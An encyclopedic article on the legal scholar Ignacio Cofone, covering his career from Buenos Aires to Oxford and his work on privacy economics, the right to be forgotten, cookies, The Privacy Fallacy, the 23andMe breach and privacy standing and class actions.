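# Ignacio Cofone: career and work on privacy, liability and AI regulation

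## Education and appointments, from Buenos Aires to Oxford

Ignacio Cofone is an Argentine-born legal scholar who works on privacy, data protection and the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). According to his Oxford Faculty of Law profile, he is Professor of Law and Regulation of AI at the University of Oxford, in both the Faculty of Law and the Institute for Ethics in AI. In his book *The Privacy Fallacy* (2023), he argued that privacy law should rest on duties not to exploit people, because individual control over data no longer protects them. Before Oxford, he taught at McGill University in Montreal and advised Canada's federal privacy regulator on law reform.

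Cofone trained as a lawyer in Buenos Aires, then studied law and economics in Europe, and then law again in the United States. Law and economics studies legal rules through the incentives, costs and benefits they create. For example, a scholar in this field asks whether a rule on data breaches gives a company a financial reason to spend money on security, who bears the loss if the company does not, and whether anyone else could have prevented the loss more cheaply. Cofone's early work on privacy starts from such questions.

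### Studies in Argentina and Europe

Cofone received a law degree (LLB) in 2010 from Austral University, a private university in greater Buenos Aires. He then worked as a legal advisor to the government of the City of Buenos Aires until 2011. These dates, and most of those that follow, come from his McGill University staff page, which lists his degrees and posts by year up to 2023.

The University of Oxford's profile *Professor Ignacio Cofone* lists degrees in both the civil law and common law traditions. In civil law countries such as Argentina, private law sits mainly in a code that judges interpret and apply. In common law countries, such as England, the United States and Canada outside Quebec, much of private law consists of past court decisions. The difference has some bearing on privacy. European countries govern data practices largely through statutes and regulators, while in the United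 States a good deal depends on which injuries courts will recognise in a lawsuit.

Cofone then earned an MA from the University of Bologna in 2012 and a joint PhD from Erasmus University Rotterdam and Hamburg University in 2015. The three universities are partners in the European Doctorate in Law and Economics, whose candidates move between them and apply the methods of economics to legal questions. The PhD carries the suffix *rer. pol.* (*rerum politicarum*, "of political matters"), which German universities attach to doctorates in economics and the social sciences, so Cofone's first doctorate is formally in social science, not law. The thesis treated privacy as an economic tradeoff.

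### Yale, New York and Montreal

In 2015 Cofone moved to Yale University, where he was a teaching fellow and, until 2017, a resident fellow of the Information Society Project, a Yale Law School research centre on law, technology and society. Resident fellows there pursue their own projects. He remains an affiliated fellow of the centre.

He took two law degrees at Yale in these years. The LLM (2016) is a one-year master's degree, and many of its students first qualified as lawyers abroad. The JSD (2018), or Doctor of the Science of Law, is a research doctorate earned by writing a dissertation, usually in order to teach law. It is very different from the JD, the usual first law degree in the United States. Cofone completed the JSD after leaving New Haven. In 2017 and 2018 he was a postdoctoral research fellow at the Information Law Institute at New York University's law school.

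McGill hired him as an assistant professor in 2018 and promoted him to associate professor in 2023. The Canadian Institute for the Administration of Justice's profile *Ignacio N. Cofone* lists his early courses as Privacy Law, Business Associations and Artificial Intelligence Law. The faculty teaches Quebec's civil law alongside the common law used in the other provinces, which suited his background in both. McGill's staff page highlights three of his publications from 2022 and 2023: two articles on privacy lawsuits and an empirical study, written with Pierre-Jean Malé, of how to choose a law review.

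From 2021 he held the Canada Research Chair in Artificial Intelligence Law and Data Governance. The federal government funds these professorships, and universities fill them by nominating candidates. Tier 1 chairs last seven years and go to researchers whom their peers regard as world leaders, while Tier 2 chairs last five years and go to emerging researchers. McGill's biography does not give the chair's tier, but Cofone had been an assistant professor for three years when he took it up, which strongly suggests Tier 2.

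He received most of his awards while at McGill. In 2019 the Canadian Institute for the Administration of Justice gave him its Charles Gonthier Fellowship. The same year, he won a Privacy Papers for Policymakers award from the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, which gives the awards to academic papers it considers useful to legislators and regulators. He received a special mention in the Council of Europe's Stefano Rodotà Award for data protection research in 2021, and an honourable mention from the Canadian Association of Law Teachers for a scholarly paper in 2022. McGill named him a Norton Rose Fulbright Faculty Scholar for 2020–2021 and awarded him the Principal's Prize for Outstanding Emerging Researcher in 2023.

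Cofone's teaching also led to a textbook, *Canadian Privacy Law: Cases and Comparative Materials*. It brings together three parts of Canadian privacy law that law schools have tended to teach separately: tort law, under which one person sues another for a wrong; statutes on personal information; and the constitutional limits on what the state may search and seize. In *New book by Professor Ignacio Cofone examines Canadian privacy cases*, the Oxford Faculty of Law calls it the first casebook to treat the country's privacy framework comprehensively. In *New book by Professor Ignacio Cofone*, the Institute for Ethics in AI traces the book to six years of teaching at McGill. The University of Ottawa gave the figure as seven when announcing an event on the book, but six better fits his arrival in 2018 and departure in 2024.

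### The Oxford post

Oxford announced Cofone's appointment as Associate Professor in Law and Regulation of AI on 23 August 2024, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *Latest news*. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *New Associate Professor in Law and Regulation of AI* describes the position as a joint post of the Faculty and the Institute, in association with Reuben College.

At Oxford, Cofone belongs to the Faculty of Law, the Institute for Ethics in AI and Reuben College. The institute operates under the Faculty of Philosophy and aims to apply the humanities to the ethical questions that AI raises. Reuben is a young college for graduate students that organises its fellowship around research themes. Its welcome notice, *New Fellows join the Reuben Community*, lists Cofone under "Ethics and Values", and as a fellow he sits on the college's governing body. He has also taken on the role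 of Associate Dean for Equality and Diversity in the law faculty.

Cofone's exact start date at Oxford is less clear than the date of the announcement. The university's notice, *Ignacio Cofone appointed Associate Professor in Law and Regulation of AI*, still described him as the current holder of the McGill chair. *Ignacio Cofone*, an author page from his Canadian publisher, Emond, dates the end of his time in that chair to 2024. Unless there was a gap between the two jobs, he moved in the last months of that year.

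Reuben College welcomed Cofone as an associate professor, but by 20 January 2026 the university's podcast Accelerating AI Ethics was introducing him as a full professor, in the episode *Is Our Privacy Law Ready for the Age of AI?* (2026). The current Oxford profiles all do the same. An associate professor at Oxford can receive the title of full Professor while staying in the same post, through a yearly exercise called Recognition of Distinction, which the law faculty described in *Bettina Lange given title of full Professor in recent Recognition of Distinction exercise*. The university can also grant the title at the moment of hiring, but only exceptionally, as the faculty explained when it advertised an *Associate Professorship of Law in a Digital World* in 2024. Since Oxford announced Cofone as an associate professor, he more likely received the title through the yearly exercise. None of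 the profiles describes his post as an endowed or statutory chair.

Cofone remains an affiliate member of Mila, the Quebec AI Institute, a machine learning research centre in Montreal. According to his Mila profile, he is working on a second book for Cambridge University Press, on how to govern people's reliance on AI systems.

His official biographies differ on his shorter stays elsewhere. McGill listed visiting positions at Oxford, St. Gallen in Switzerland, Bar-Ilan in Israel and Torcuato Di Tella in Buenos Aires. The Quebec Writers' Federation's author page, *Ignacio Cofone*, lists Tilburg, in the Netherlands, instead of Bar-Ilan. The Oxford law faculty's list is the longest. It includes St. Gallen, Bar-Ilan, Tilburg, Di Tella, New York University and Paris Panthéon-Assas, but omits Oxford itself, presumably because he is now a permanent member there. Some of the differences must come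 from when the lists were written. None of them mentions the Centre de recherche en droit public, the Université de Montréal's public law research centre, which calls him a former researcher in *About (and Around) Ignacio Cofone's The Privacy Fallacy*.

### Data protection law, consent and inference

Data protection law governs how organisations may collect, use and share information about identifiable people. It is narrower than privacy law, which also covers a neighbour spying with a telescope or a police officer searching a phone. The best-known data protection law is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. Canada has two such federal statutes. The Privacy Act, from 1983, covers how government institutions handle personal information, and the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) covers the private sector.

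Much of this law relies on what this account calls the consent model, which leaves individuals to protect themselves by agreeing to or refusing data practices. For example, a shop that wants to record what its customers buy writes a notice explaining what it will collect and why. The customer accepts, usually without reading the notice. The shop may then use the data for the purposes in the notice, and the customer may usually ask to see the data, correct it or withdraw consent. The regulator mainly checks that the notice was accurate and the consent genuine.

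There is a respectable economic argument for the arrangement. People differ in how much they mind a shop knowing their purchases, and some would gladly trade the information for a discount. A rule that lets each person choose can suit all of them, unlike a blanket ban or blanket permission. But the argument holds only if people can tell roughly what they are giving up when they choose.

Cofone doubts that they can. The legal scholar Elana Zeide, in her review of his book, *Privacy Loss and Harm in an Era of Inference* (Zeide, 2024), described its target as privacy law's emphasis on "individual control and procedural compliance". Cofone criticises "consent and control", and control is the broader idea. European law allows organisations to process data on several grounds other than consent, such as the need to perform a contract, so a criticism of consent alone would miss much of what the European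 rules do. Even where consent is not the legal ground, people have rights to see, correct and sometimes delete their data, but they must still find the problem and use the right themselves.

The difficulty is greatest with inferences. An inference is new information about a person, such as a credit score or a predicted illness, that a system derives from other data. Suppose the shop trains a statistical model on the purchases of a million customers, some of whom are known to have developed diabetes. The model identifies which buying patterns tended to precede the diagnosis. The shop then runs the model on another customer's purchases to estimate the probability that this person has diabetes or soon will.

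That customer agreed to have their groceries recorded but never disclosed anything about their health. The shop may not have known the prediction was possible when it sent the notice, so even a careful reader could not have taken it into account. Refusing would have helped only in part, because the pattern came from other people's data, and a few facts from another source might be enough to apply it to the customer. Even a wrong prediction can do damage, since an insurer who acts on it still charges the customer more.

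Cofone therefore focuses on what an organisation does with data after collecting it, rather than on the moment of collection. In the Accelerating AI Ethics episode, he and the host, Caroline Green, discussed how rules on data use could prevent exploitation while leaving room for innovation. They also discussed harms that are "relational rather than individual", meaning they arise from the connections between people's data, as the diabetes prediction does.

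## Privacy as an economic tradeoff: the doctoral work

In his doctoral thesis, *Privacy Tradeoffs in Information Technology Law*, Cofone (2015) asked whether data protection law makes economic sense. He defended it in Rotterdam on 8 December 2015. The thesis covers privacy between private parties, such as a user and a social network, but not state surveillance. Cofone developed the theory in two chapters, then applied it to European policy disputes over the right to be forgotten and cookies.

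### How protection can increase information

Information has the features of what economists call a public good. One person's use of it leaves no less for others, and once it is disclosed, its source can do little to stop people from copying it. People tend to produce too little of such goods because they capture only part of the benefit. For example, a patient who shares a medical history with researchers may help thousands of future patients who will never pay for it.

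Technology has also made personal information easy to collect and harder for people to protect. A shop that wanted to record each customer's name, purchases and time in every aisle would once have needed staff to follow people around, and the customers would have noticed. A website can do the same with an algorithm, cheaply and without visitors seeing it.

Around 1980, the legal scholar Richard Posner and the economist George Stigler extended this reasoning to argue that privacy deprives society of information. Posner treated privacy mainly as concealment, as when a job applicant hides a bad record and the employer hires the wrong person. The argument relies on the Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, which holds that if rights are clear and people can bargain easily, a good ends up with whoever values it most, regardless of who owned it at the start. A privacy law would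 then change who gets paid for information but not who ends up with it, and concealment would make markets work worse.

Cofone accepts the theorem but points to an exception for goods that do not exist yet. Much personal information online becomes available only when someone discloses it, and disclosure carries risks such as fraud, embarrassment or a higher insurance premium. If the company owns whatever users reveal, users bear the risk without compensation and reveal less. A right to exclude others from the information restores some of the incentive to disclose it. His example is people who stay off social networks because of privacy concerns, though he does not estimate how many there are.

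Protection therefore keeps existing information from some people who could use it, but encourages the disclosure of new information. Cofone draws the amount of information available at each level of protection as a hump-shaped curve. It peaks somewhere between no protection, where people disclose little, and a total ban on disclosure, where nothing circulates. For this reason, he calls privacy and access to information "often complementary rights" in the published abstract of *Privacy Tradeoffs in Information Technology Law* (2015). But the curve is a theoretical sketch and is not fitted to data, so a legislator cannot use it to determine whether more protection would increase or reduce the information available.

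The curve starts above zero because people produced personal information long before any law protected it. Cofone explains this by treating the information as a by-product, like manure from livestock farming. In his model, a person who uses a service by an amount *x* produces information *y* in fixed proportion, so that *y* = *ax*. The use brings a benefit *v*(*x*), and the information brings an expected cost *C*(*y*). The person maximises *v*(*x*) − *C*(*ax*) and stops where *v*′(*x*) = *aC*′(*ax*), which is where the benefit of a little more use equals the added privacy cost. If the law lowers that cost, the person uses the service more and discloses more.

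To consider what kind of right people should have over their data, Cofone uses a distinction from the American legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed. Under a property rule, a company needs a person's consent to take their data, at a price the two agree on. Under a liability rule, it may take the data without consent but must pay for any harm, at a price a court or legislature sets.

Cofone rejects full ownership of personal data. Under it, users would still face take-it-or-leave-it terms. They would also sell their data piece by piece, although most of the value and the danger arise when someone combines the pieces. At the time, marketers could buy details of about a thousand people for some fifty dollars, while one estimate valued all Europeans' data at 315 billion euros. A company that had already paid for data would also have little reason to guard it. Strict liability, under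 which the company pays for harm even without fault, would deal with that last problem. But victims of identity theft often cannot prove whose database leaked, and many small companies could not afford the damages.

He therefore favours something in between, and compares it to copyright. An author can license a book for one use and keep the other rights, and European law similarly limits a company to the purpose for which it collected the data. To encourage the production of information, he also considers giving weaker protection to what companies derive through data mining than to what people hand over themselves. This fits poorly with his later work, because the derived information would include many of the inferences that he came to see as a central failure of individual control.

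### Choices that reverse over time

People say they value their privacy highly but give it up for very little. In a study by Alessandro Acquisti and Jens Grossklags, almost 90% of respondents declared a high concern for privacy, and almost 90% of those accepted a loyalty card that put their name and home address at risk of disclosure. Acquisti and others have explained this "privacy paradox" as a failure of self-control. On their account, people discount hyperbolically, meaning that a month's delay matters much more to them if it starts today than if it starts next year. They therefore plan to protect their privacy in the future but give it up when the time comes.

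Cofone argues that a perfectly rational person can also make this pattern of choices if a promised reward might disappear during the wait and that risk, which economists call the hazard rate, falls over time. His example, adapted from a 1998 paper by Peter Sozou, is a choice between cake, worth 2, and wine, worth 3. The expected value of each is its full value multiplied by the probability that it will still be available after the wait.

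| Delay | Probability of survival | Expected value of cake | Expected value of wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 month | 1/2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 months | 1/3 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 3 months | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The person prefers cake now (2) to wine in one month (1.5), but prefers wine in three months (0.75) to cake in two months (0.67). The person's tastes have not changed. The preference reverses because the risk that a surviving promise will fail drops from one in two in the first month to one in three in the second and one in four in the third. (Cofone's hazard column gives 50%, 27% and 8%, which appear to be the monthly falls in the survival probability, with 27 a mistake for 17.) If the risk stayed at one in two, wine in three months would be worth only 0.375 and cake in two months 0.5, so the person would choose cake both times.

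The example also shows why the two explanations call for different policies. Suppose two months pass and both promises still hold. The wine, due in another month, now has a three in four chance of arriving, so it is worth 2.25, compared with 2 for cake today. The rational person waits for the wine, as planned, but a hyperbolic discounter faces the same choice as on the first day, between cake today and wine in a month, and takes the cake.

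The hyperbolic discounter would benefit from a way to commit in advance, as a dieter does by keeping no sweets at home. For internet users, this might mean a tool that blocks disclosure. The rational person doesn't need such a tool and may be worse off with it, since new information could give them a good reason to change their mind. They would rather pay for flexibility, such as the ability to delete data later.

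Internet users do not know the risk of a privacy breach, partly because companies pass data on without telling them. Cofone shows in an appendix that a constant but unknown hazard rate can produce the same pattern. If the possible rates follow an exponential distribution, the average probability that a promise lasts for a time *t* is 1/(1 + *kt*), where *k* is the average rate. With *k* = 1, this gives the fractions in the table. Intuitively, a promise that has already lasted a while is probably one of the safer ones.

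The model is neat but fits privacy only loosely. The risk in the table destroys a reward, whereas a privacy breach causes a loss. The experimental evidence is also mixed. Janice Tsai and colleagues found that shoppers would pay extra to buy from sites with better privacy protection when the information was easy to see, which suggests a lack of information more than a lack of willpower. But Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein found that people demanded over five times as much to give up privacy as they would pay to protect it. The ratio for other goods is about three, and neither theory of discounting explains the difference.

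Cofone's own evidence that people want flexibility is thin. He notes that in September 2013 Google searches for "delete data" were common, while searches for "stop sharing data" were almost absent. He also designed an experiment to separate the two explanations, but the thesis contains only his predictions of the outcome. Shoppers would choose between, for example, a $10 discount card that exposed their name and email address and a $7 card that did not. Some would have to pay to commit in advance, and others to keep the choice open.

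### The right to be forgotten

A right to delete data looks attractive if users need flexibility. The European Commission proposed one in January 2012, in its draft General Data Protection Regulation. People who had consented to the use of their data could withdraw consent and demand deletion without proving harm.

Cofone thought the draft treated two different situations as one. In the first, a person posts something about themselves and regrets it, like the American trainee teacher whose university expelled her over a photo captioned "drunken pirate". In the second, someone else publishes the information. Flexibility helps only in the first, because the person chose to disclose the information. Most of the drawbacks arise in the second. A website risks a large fine for wrongly keeping a page but very little for wrongly deleting it, so it will delete whenever it is in doubt. He therefore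 proposed limiting the right to deletion to what people post themselves and leaving the rest to traditional privacy law.

Even this narrower right could backfire. People who trust that they can delete their data may share more, and then find that copies survive elsewhere. Economists call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman's disputed claim that car safety rules led people to drive more recklessly. There is some evidence of it in privacy. Laura Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein found that feeling in control can lead people to disclose so much that their actual risk increases. Cofone treats the size of the effect for a right to be forgotten as an open empirical question.

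He also criticized *Google v. Spain*, the 2014 judgment that many people thought had created the right to be forgotten. Mario Costeja had asked Google to remove links to newspaper notices from 1998 about the auction of his house over social security debts. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that search engines must remove links to information that has become inadequate, irrelevant or excessive. Cofone read this as an application of older rights, because claimants still had to show a breach of existing law. He objected that the newspaper could lawfully keep the notices online while the public could no longer find them through Google. He also argued that a page ranks highly because many people consider it relevant. This argument is less convincing, since many people may be curious about a neighbour's old debts without good reason to know about them.

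### Cookies and default settings

Cookies are small files that a website stores on a visitor's device to recognise it later. Advertisers use them to track people's interests. The European Union's e-Privacy Directive of 2002 gave users a right to refuse them, and an amendment in 2009 required consent instead. Countries applied the new rule differently. Cofone's two main cases are the Netherlands, which required explicit consent, and the United Kingdom, which accepted implied consent.

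Default settings strongly affect what people choose in practice, though they should make no difference to well-informed, rational users who can switch with almost no effort. In Austria, where people are organ donors unless they object, 99.98% are donors, compared with 12% in Germany, where they must sign up. Cofone relies on this evidence of inertia, although he had defended users as rational when explaining the privacy paradox. He partly reconciles the two positions by noting that learning about cookies may take users more effort than it is worth.

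Legislators can use defaults in two ways. A policy default relies on inertia to keep people in the option the legislator prefers. A penalty default puts the better-informed party at a disadvantage, so that it has to explain itself to persuade the other side to switch. Cofone interprets the cookie rule as a penalty default because websites that wanted to track visitors would have to tell them what cookies do.

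The plan failed because the websites designed the consent request and profited when users agreed. Cofone compares them to American banks, which had to obtain customers' consent for overdraft coverage. The banks offered the option to "keep my account working the same", and most customers took it. Many websites shut out anyone who refused consent. In their Dutch review, *Ignacio Nicolás Cofone, Privacy Tradeoffs in Information Technology Law* (2017), Michiel Rhoen and Gerrit-Jan Zwenne quote his conclusion that users in the stricter countries "did not end up being more informed".

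Cofone suggests an active choice, in which users must pick an option and there is no default. He would also treat session cookies, which disappear when the browser closes, differently from permanent ones. If the law restricts all cookies equally, websites will keep the most profitable, which are often the most invasive. Finally, he would move the choice from websites to browsers. Browser makers lose less when users refuse tracking, and regulators would have only a few companies to supervise. Rhoen and Zwenne found this last proposal convincing. The argument is weakest for Google, which makes Chrome but earns most of its money from advertising. Cofone returned to cookies in a 2017 article, *The Way the Cookie Crumbles*.

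### Objections from Leiden, and privacy as a right

Zwenne is a professor at Leiden, where Rhoen was writing a doctoral thesis on consumer contracts and data protection. They praised Cofone's case against full ownership of data but questioned several of his assumptions, including that personal data become less harmful with age. They replied that algorithms keep finding new patterns in historical data and that old records can make a profile more accurate. Cofone's position is a little more careful than this suggests, since he expects the commercial value of data to fall quickly but the harm to the person to fall only slowly. Their objection still holds, though, because better algorithms can restore the commercial value too.

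Rhoen and Zwenne also thought Cofone had neglected market power. He does recognise that users face take-it-or-leave-it terms, and argues from this against full ownership. But he recommends that the law largely enforce the voluntary choices of users and networks, which is hard to defend if one network dominates and the alternative is to stay off it.

Their third objection concerns data produced as a by-product of a service. Cofone wants protection to depend partly on who bore the cost of generating the data, but the price of the service often covers that cost already. He has a good answer, because the cost he has in mind is the user's risk of a later breach, which the price may not reflect.

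The reviewers welcomed an approach that did not start from fundamental rights, and so did not ask what such an approach leaves out. The European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights both protect privacy as a right. In one of Cofone's own examples, an insurer secretly learns of an illness and raises the premium, which harms the patient, who doesn't know why it happened. But if friends find out which romantic comedy someone watched last night, and that person never learns that they know, Cofone counts no harm. Someone who believes in a right to privacy would say that a stranger who secretly reads a diary has wronged its owner, even if the owner never finds out. A cost-benefit account does not count that wrong. It also allows small gains to many people to outweigh a serious loss to one, which rights are usually meant to prevent.

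Cofone anticipates part of this objection. He accepts that efficiency supports a narrower idea of privacy than human rights do. He concludes that efficiency is a poor argument against privacy but a good one for it where the two approaches agree, and he calls the exact level of protection "ultimately, a value judgment". This is a fair defence of his general theory, which gives even someone who cares only about total welfare a reason to want some data protection. It works less well for the right to be forgotten, where he uses costs to argue for a narrower right. The largest of those costs is to freedom of expression, and a defender of privacy cannot dismiss it as a matter of money because expression is also a fundamental right. But a court that treats privacy as fundamental could reasonably give much less weight than he does to small companies' compliance costs.

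## Liability for privacy harm: The Privacy Fallacy and the articles around it

The wrong done by a stranger who secretly reads a diary is close to the centre of *The Privacy Fallacy*, the book that Cofone published with Cambridge University Press in 2023, though it had little place in the thesis eight years earlier. The title refers to a contradiction in how people treat privacy. They accept that it has value in itself, but when protecting it, they count only physical or economic damage as real.

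In the Accelerating AI Ethics episode, Cofone gave the example of an employee with an invisible disability. A malicious colleague tells a biased employer about it, and the employer fires the employee. A court can remedy the dismissal, but the colleague has separately wronged the employee, and getting the job back doesn't remedy that.

### Why individual choice fails

Cofone calls the existing approach to privacy "traditionalist". It treats data practices as something like a contract, in which a person gives up information in exchange for a service. He explains in the book's introduction that this approach assumes people can make data decisions that leave them better off, and legislators can foresee harms and write rules to prevent them. He rejects both assumptions.

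The first depends on what he calls the myth of rationality, the idea that a well-informed consumer reads the terms and weighs the risks. A privacy policy may say only that a company shares data with third parties, and even a careful reader cannot tell whether that means storage on another firm's secure server, access for advertisers, or sale to data brokers, which compile and sell profiles of people. The argument is compatible with the thesis, where Cofone defended users as rational, because those users did not know the risk of a breach either.

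A second myth, the apathy myth, is that people who give away their data do not care about privacy. On the podcast, Cofone replied that they may not mind losing control of their information, but they do mind discrimination, identity theft and political manipulation. This is plausible, but it is in slight tension with the book's main claim, because most of these are the tangible consequences that he thinks people focus on too much.

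Clearer policies would not solve the problem, because companies can still infer things about a person from other people's data, as in the diabetes example. Companies also design how choices are presented, as websites did with the cookie requests that Cofone studied in his thesis. In the book he discusses such designs as "dark patterns", which steer people into decisions against their own interests.

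Cofone concludes that rules prescribing procedures have a different weakness, which is that a company can comply with them and still discriminate. In 2016 journalists found that Facebook let advertisers hide housing adverts from users by race. After a lawsuit, the company removed its "ethnic affinity" filter, but advertisers could still select people who liked Telemundo, a Spanish-language television network. The example is stronger evidence against privacy law than against law in general, because the US Justice Department sued Facebook's parent company under housing law in 2022 and obtained changes to how it delivers housing adverts.

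Cofone therefore wants privacy law to borrow from tort law. Contract law works when both sides know what they are exchanging, as when someone buys groceries. Tort law also covers people who agreed to nothing, such as the neighbours of a polluting factory. He would still have regulators work to reduce systemic risks. He calls giving individuals more control, including through the right to be forgotten, a "band-aid solution", though his thesis had defended a narrow version of that right.

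On the podcast, he reduced the proposal to a single provision that would make a company liable if it privately benefited from using people's information against them or from exposing them to known harms. This duty not to exploit people would apply even if the company had broken no specific rule about collecting data.

### What counts as privacy harm

The Privacy Fallacy defines privacy harm as the exploitation of a person through their information. Exploitation means profiting from the information while disregarding the harm this causes the person. Cofone distinguishes it from the loss of privacy itself and from any later damage. An app that shows a person's location to their partner can illustrate the difference.

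| Concept | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy loss | Someone learns more about a person | The partner sees where the person is |
| Privacy harm | Someone exploits the person through their information | The app company sells the location, ignoring the danger of stalking |
| Consequential harm | The person suffers a later loss, such as fraud, injury or dismissal | A stalker buys the location and attacks the person |
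| Rule breach | Someone does what a statute or contract forbids | The company fails to give a required notice |

Cofone wants liability to cover companies that exploit people while following every rule. Breaking a rule doesn't always involve exploitation, as when a company files a form late.

The definition's limits are unclear. The malicious colleague exploits the employee but makes no money from it. Cofone later wrote of "self-serving ends", which would include malice, but this wording still leaves out some harmful surveillance. In *Recognizing Privacy Harm* (2026), Elana Zeide objects that schools and hospitals often monitor people to protect them, which doesn't fit well with a model based on exploitation. A school that reads pupils' messages to prevent self-harm may damage their trust and independence without any selfish motive. Cofone's earlier test, in an article on who may sue, handles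 this case better because it depends on whether a loss of privacy offends values such as autonomy, dignity and intimacy.

### The 23andMe breach

Between April and September 2023, an attacker tried passwords stolen from other websites on 23andMe, a company that tests customers' DNA for ancestry and disease risk. The attacker got into 18,222 accounts, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation into a data breach at 23andMe* (2025). Those accounts exposed details such as the names, locations and ethnic origins of almost 7 million other customers, who had opted into DNA Relatives, a feature that shared these details with genetic matches. Raw DNA and health information were at risk in the accounts the attacker entered.

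Cofone wrote about the breach that October in *The 23andMe data breach reveals the vulnerabilities of our interconnected data*, an article for The Conversation. He originally wrote that the hackers had obtained information about thousands of people who did not use the service. Stuff (2023) printed the article with a correction that limited this claim to users who had opted into DNA Relatives.

His broader point about relatives still holds. Siblings share about half their DNA, so a man's raw data can be used to better estimate the odds that his sister carries a gene for a disease. Cohen (2025) likewise warned the US Senate that genetic testing exposes relatives "who never consented". But the hackers did not necessarily learn anything about a particular relative, because they would first have had to identify that person.

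| Legal approach | Customers whose data the attacker reached | Relatives who never used 23andMe |
|---|---|---|
| Consent model | Little, if they accepted the terms and the company kept to them | Nothing, since nobody asked them |
| Rule breach | Official findings and a fine, but no compensation from the regulators | The same |
| Consequential harm | Compensation for proven losses, such as fraud | Compensation only if they can trace a loss to the breach |
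| Cofone's privacy harm | Compensation for the exposure itself, plus any later losses | A possible claim, but hard to prove |

Asking every relative for consent would not help. Murphy notes that the Illinois genetic privacy law does not require it and that companies would find it nearly impossible.

The regulators found serious security failures. The company had kept extra login checks optional to avoid inconveniencing users, and fewer than 22% of customers had turned on such a check or a comparable safeguard. The UK regulator fined the company £2.31 million (*23andMe fined £2.31 million for failing to protect UK users’ genetic data*, 2025). That is about £15 for each of the 155,592 UK residents affected, and none of it goes to them. Canada could not fine the company under its current law, as CP24 reported in *Joint investigation from Canada and UK says 23andMe failed to protect user* (2025).

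Customers also sued, and the US settlement offers up to $165 to people whose health data was exposed and $100 to residents of certain states, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Clients Navigate Uncertain Future Two Years After Breach*. Those payments come close to compensating people for the exposure itself, while people with extraordinary losses, such as identity fraud, can claim up to $10,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Seeks Court Approval of $50 Million Data Breach Deal* (2025).

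The total came to $46.75 million for about 6.4 million US residents, according to Quartz (2026). An equal split would give each of them just over $7, before legal fees. Insurers paid about $13 million of the first $14.3 million, according to Insurance Journal (2026), so the company itself paid little of that part.

Cofone's provision fits the customers' case well. Attacks with stolen passwords were a widely known risk, and 23andMe benefited from a simpler login. Customers could make the same argument about fault in an ordinary negligence claim, but Cofone would treat the exposure itself as an injury, so they would not have to wait for fraud and then prove where the thief found their data. However, 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and an insolvent company cannot pay in full under any theory of harm. Cofone had raised a similar objection to strict liability in his thesis.

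### Who may sue in federal court

US federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury. The Supreme Court applied this rule to privacy in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because a TransUnion credit report flagged him as a possible match for someone on a government list of terrorists and other security threats. He sued on behalf of a class of more than 8,000 people with similar alerts. Many alleged no harm beyond the breach of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action* (2021).

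The Court held that breach of a statute is not enough, and that an intangible injury counts only if it has a close relationship to a harm that American courts have traditionally accepted as grounds for a lawsuit. TransUnion had sent misleading reports on 1,853 class members to other businesses. This resembled defamation, so those people could seek damages over the inaccurate files. The other 6,332 could not, because TransUnion had kept their alerts in its own files.

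In *Privacy Standing* (2022), Cofone proposed that judges take three steps:

1. Ask whether the person lost privacy, which is a question of fact.
2. Ask whether the loss was a privacy harm, judged by the values that privacy protects.
3. Ask whether tort law or a statute makes that harm a legal wrong.

For the first step, Cofone represents an observer's beliefs as a bell curve that narrows as the observer learns more. This does not require certainty about what the observer knows. His example in *Certifying Privacy Class Actions* (2023) is Google estimating what a user would pay for a flight. Google starts from the general population, then narrows the range using the user's age and interest in four-star hotels. Suppose the first estimate is $350, with a standard deviation of $150. A second, independent clue of equal precision would reduce the standard deviation to 150/√2, or about $106, so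 the user would lose some privacy without disclosing what they would pay.

Caprice Roberts, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, was persuaded that the steps would help courts hear good claims without letting in too many lawsuits. Cofone compares privacy harms to pollution, which may also injure people long after the event and in ways that are hard to trace. The third step is the weak point, because he would let a statutory wrong support standing once a judge has found privacy harm, but under *TransUnion* the harm must also resemble a traditional one. His test may satisfy the Court when the case resembles an old privacy tort, such as intrusion into someone's private affairs, but may not when it involves a newer kind of inference.

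Daniel Solove and Danielle Citron share his objection to the ruling, arguing in *Standing and Privacy Harms* (2021) that the Court had essentially nullified private lawsuits as a way to enforce many privacy laws. The Institute for Legal Reform (2022), part of the US Chamber of Commerce, defended the ruling as a limit on "no-injury" lawsuits and on separation-of-powers grounds. On this view, enforcing a statute on behalf of the public is the government's job, and private people can sue only if they have been injured themselves.

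### When claimants may sue together

Few people would sue alone for the sums involved. Even a deliberate breach of the Fair Credit Reporting Act brings statutory damages of only $100 to $1,000. A private right of action, which Cofone also proposed for Canada, therefore depends on class actions. But the members of a class must have legal or factual questions in common, and when they seek damages, the common questions must usually predominate over individual ones. Defendants can contest this by pointing out that one member suffered identity theft, another lost a job and a third noticed nothing.

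Cofone responds by looking at what happened before these losses diverged. If one data practice exposed everyone, they share a loss of privacy, which he calls "opacity loss" in the essay to distinguish it from harm. Where the law requires no proof of harm, as in some state courts, that shared loss could be enough to form a class. In federal court, it would create a presumption that the members also share an intangible harm. If their later losses came from different data practices, the plaintiffs would have to prove what they had in common.

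He applies this to *TransUnion* and argues that the whole class shared a loss when the company labelled its members as possible terrorists. The example fits his measure poorly, because opacity loss grows as an observer's estimate becomes more accurate, and a false label makes it less accurate. The class members had good reason to complain of an unfair and dangerous label, but this seems closer to defamation than to a loss of opacity.

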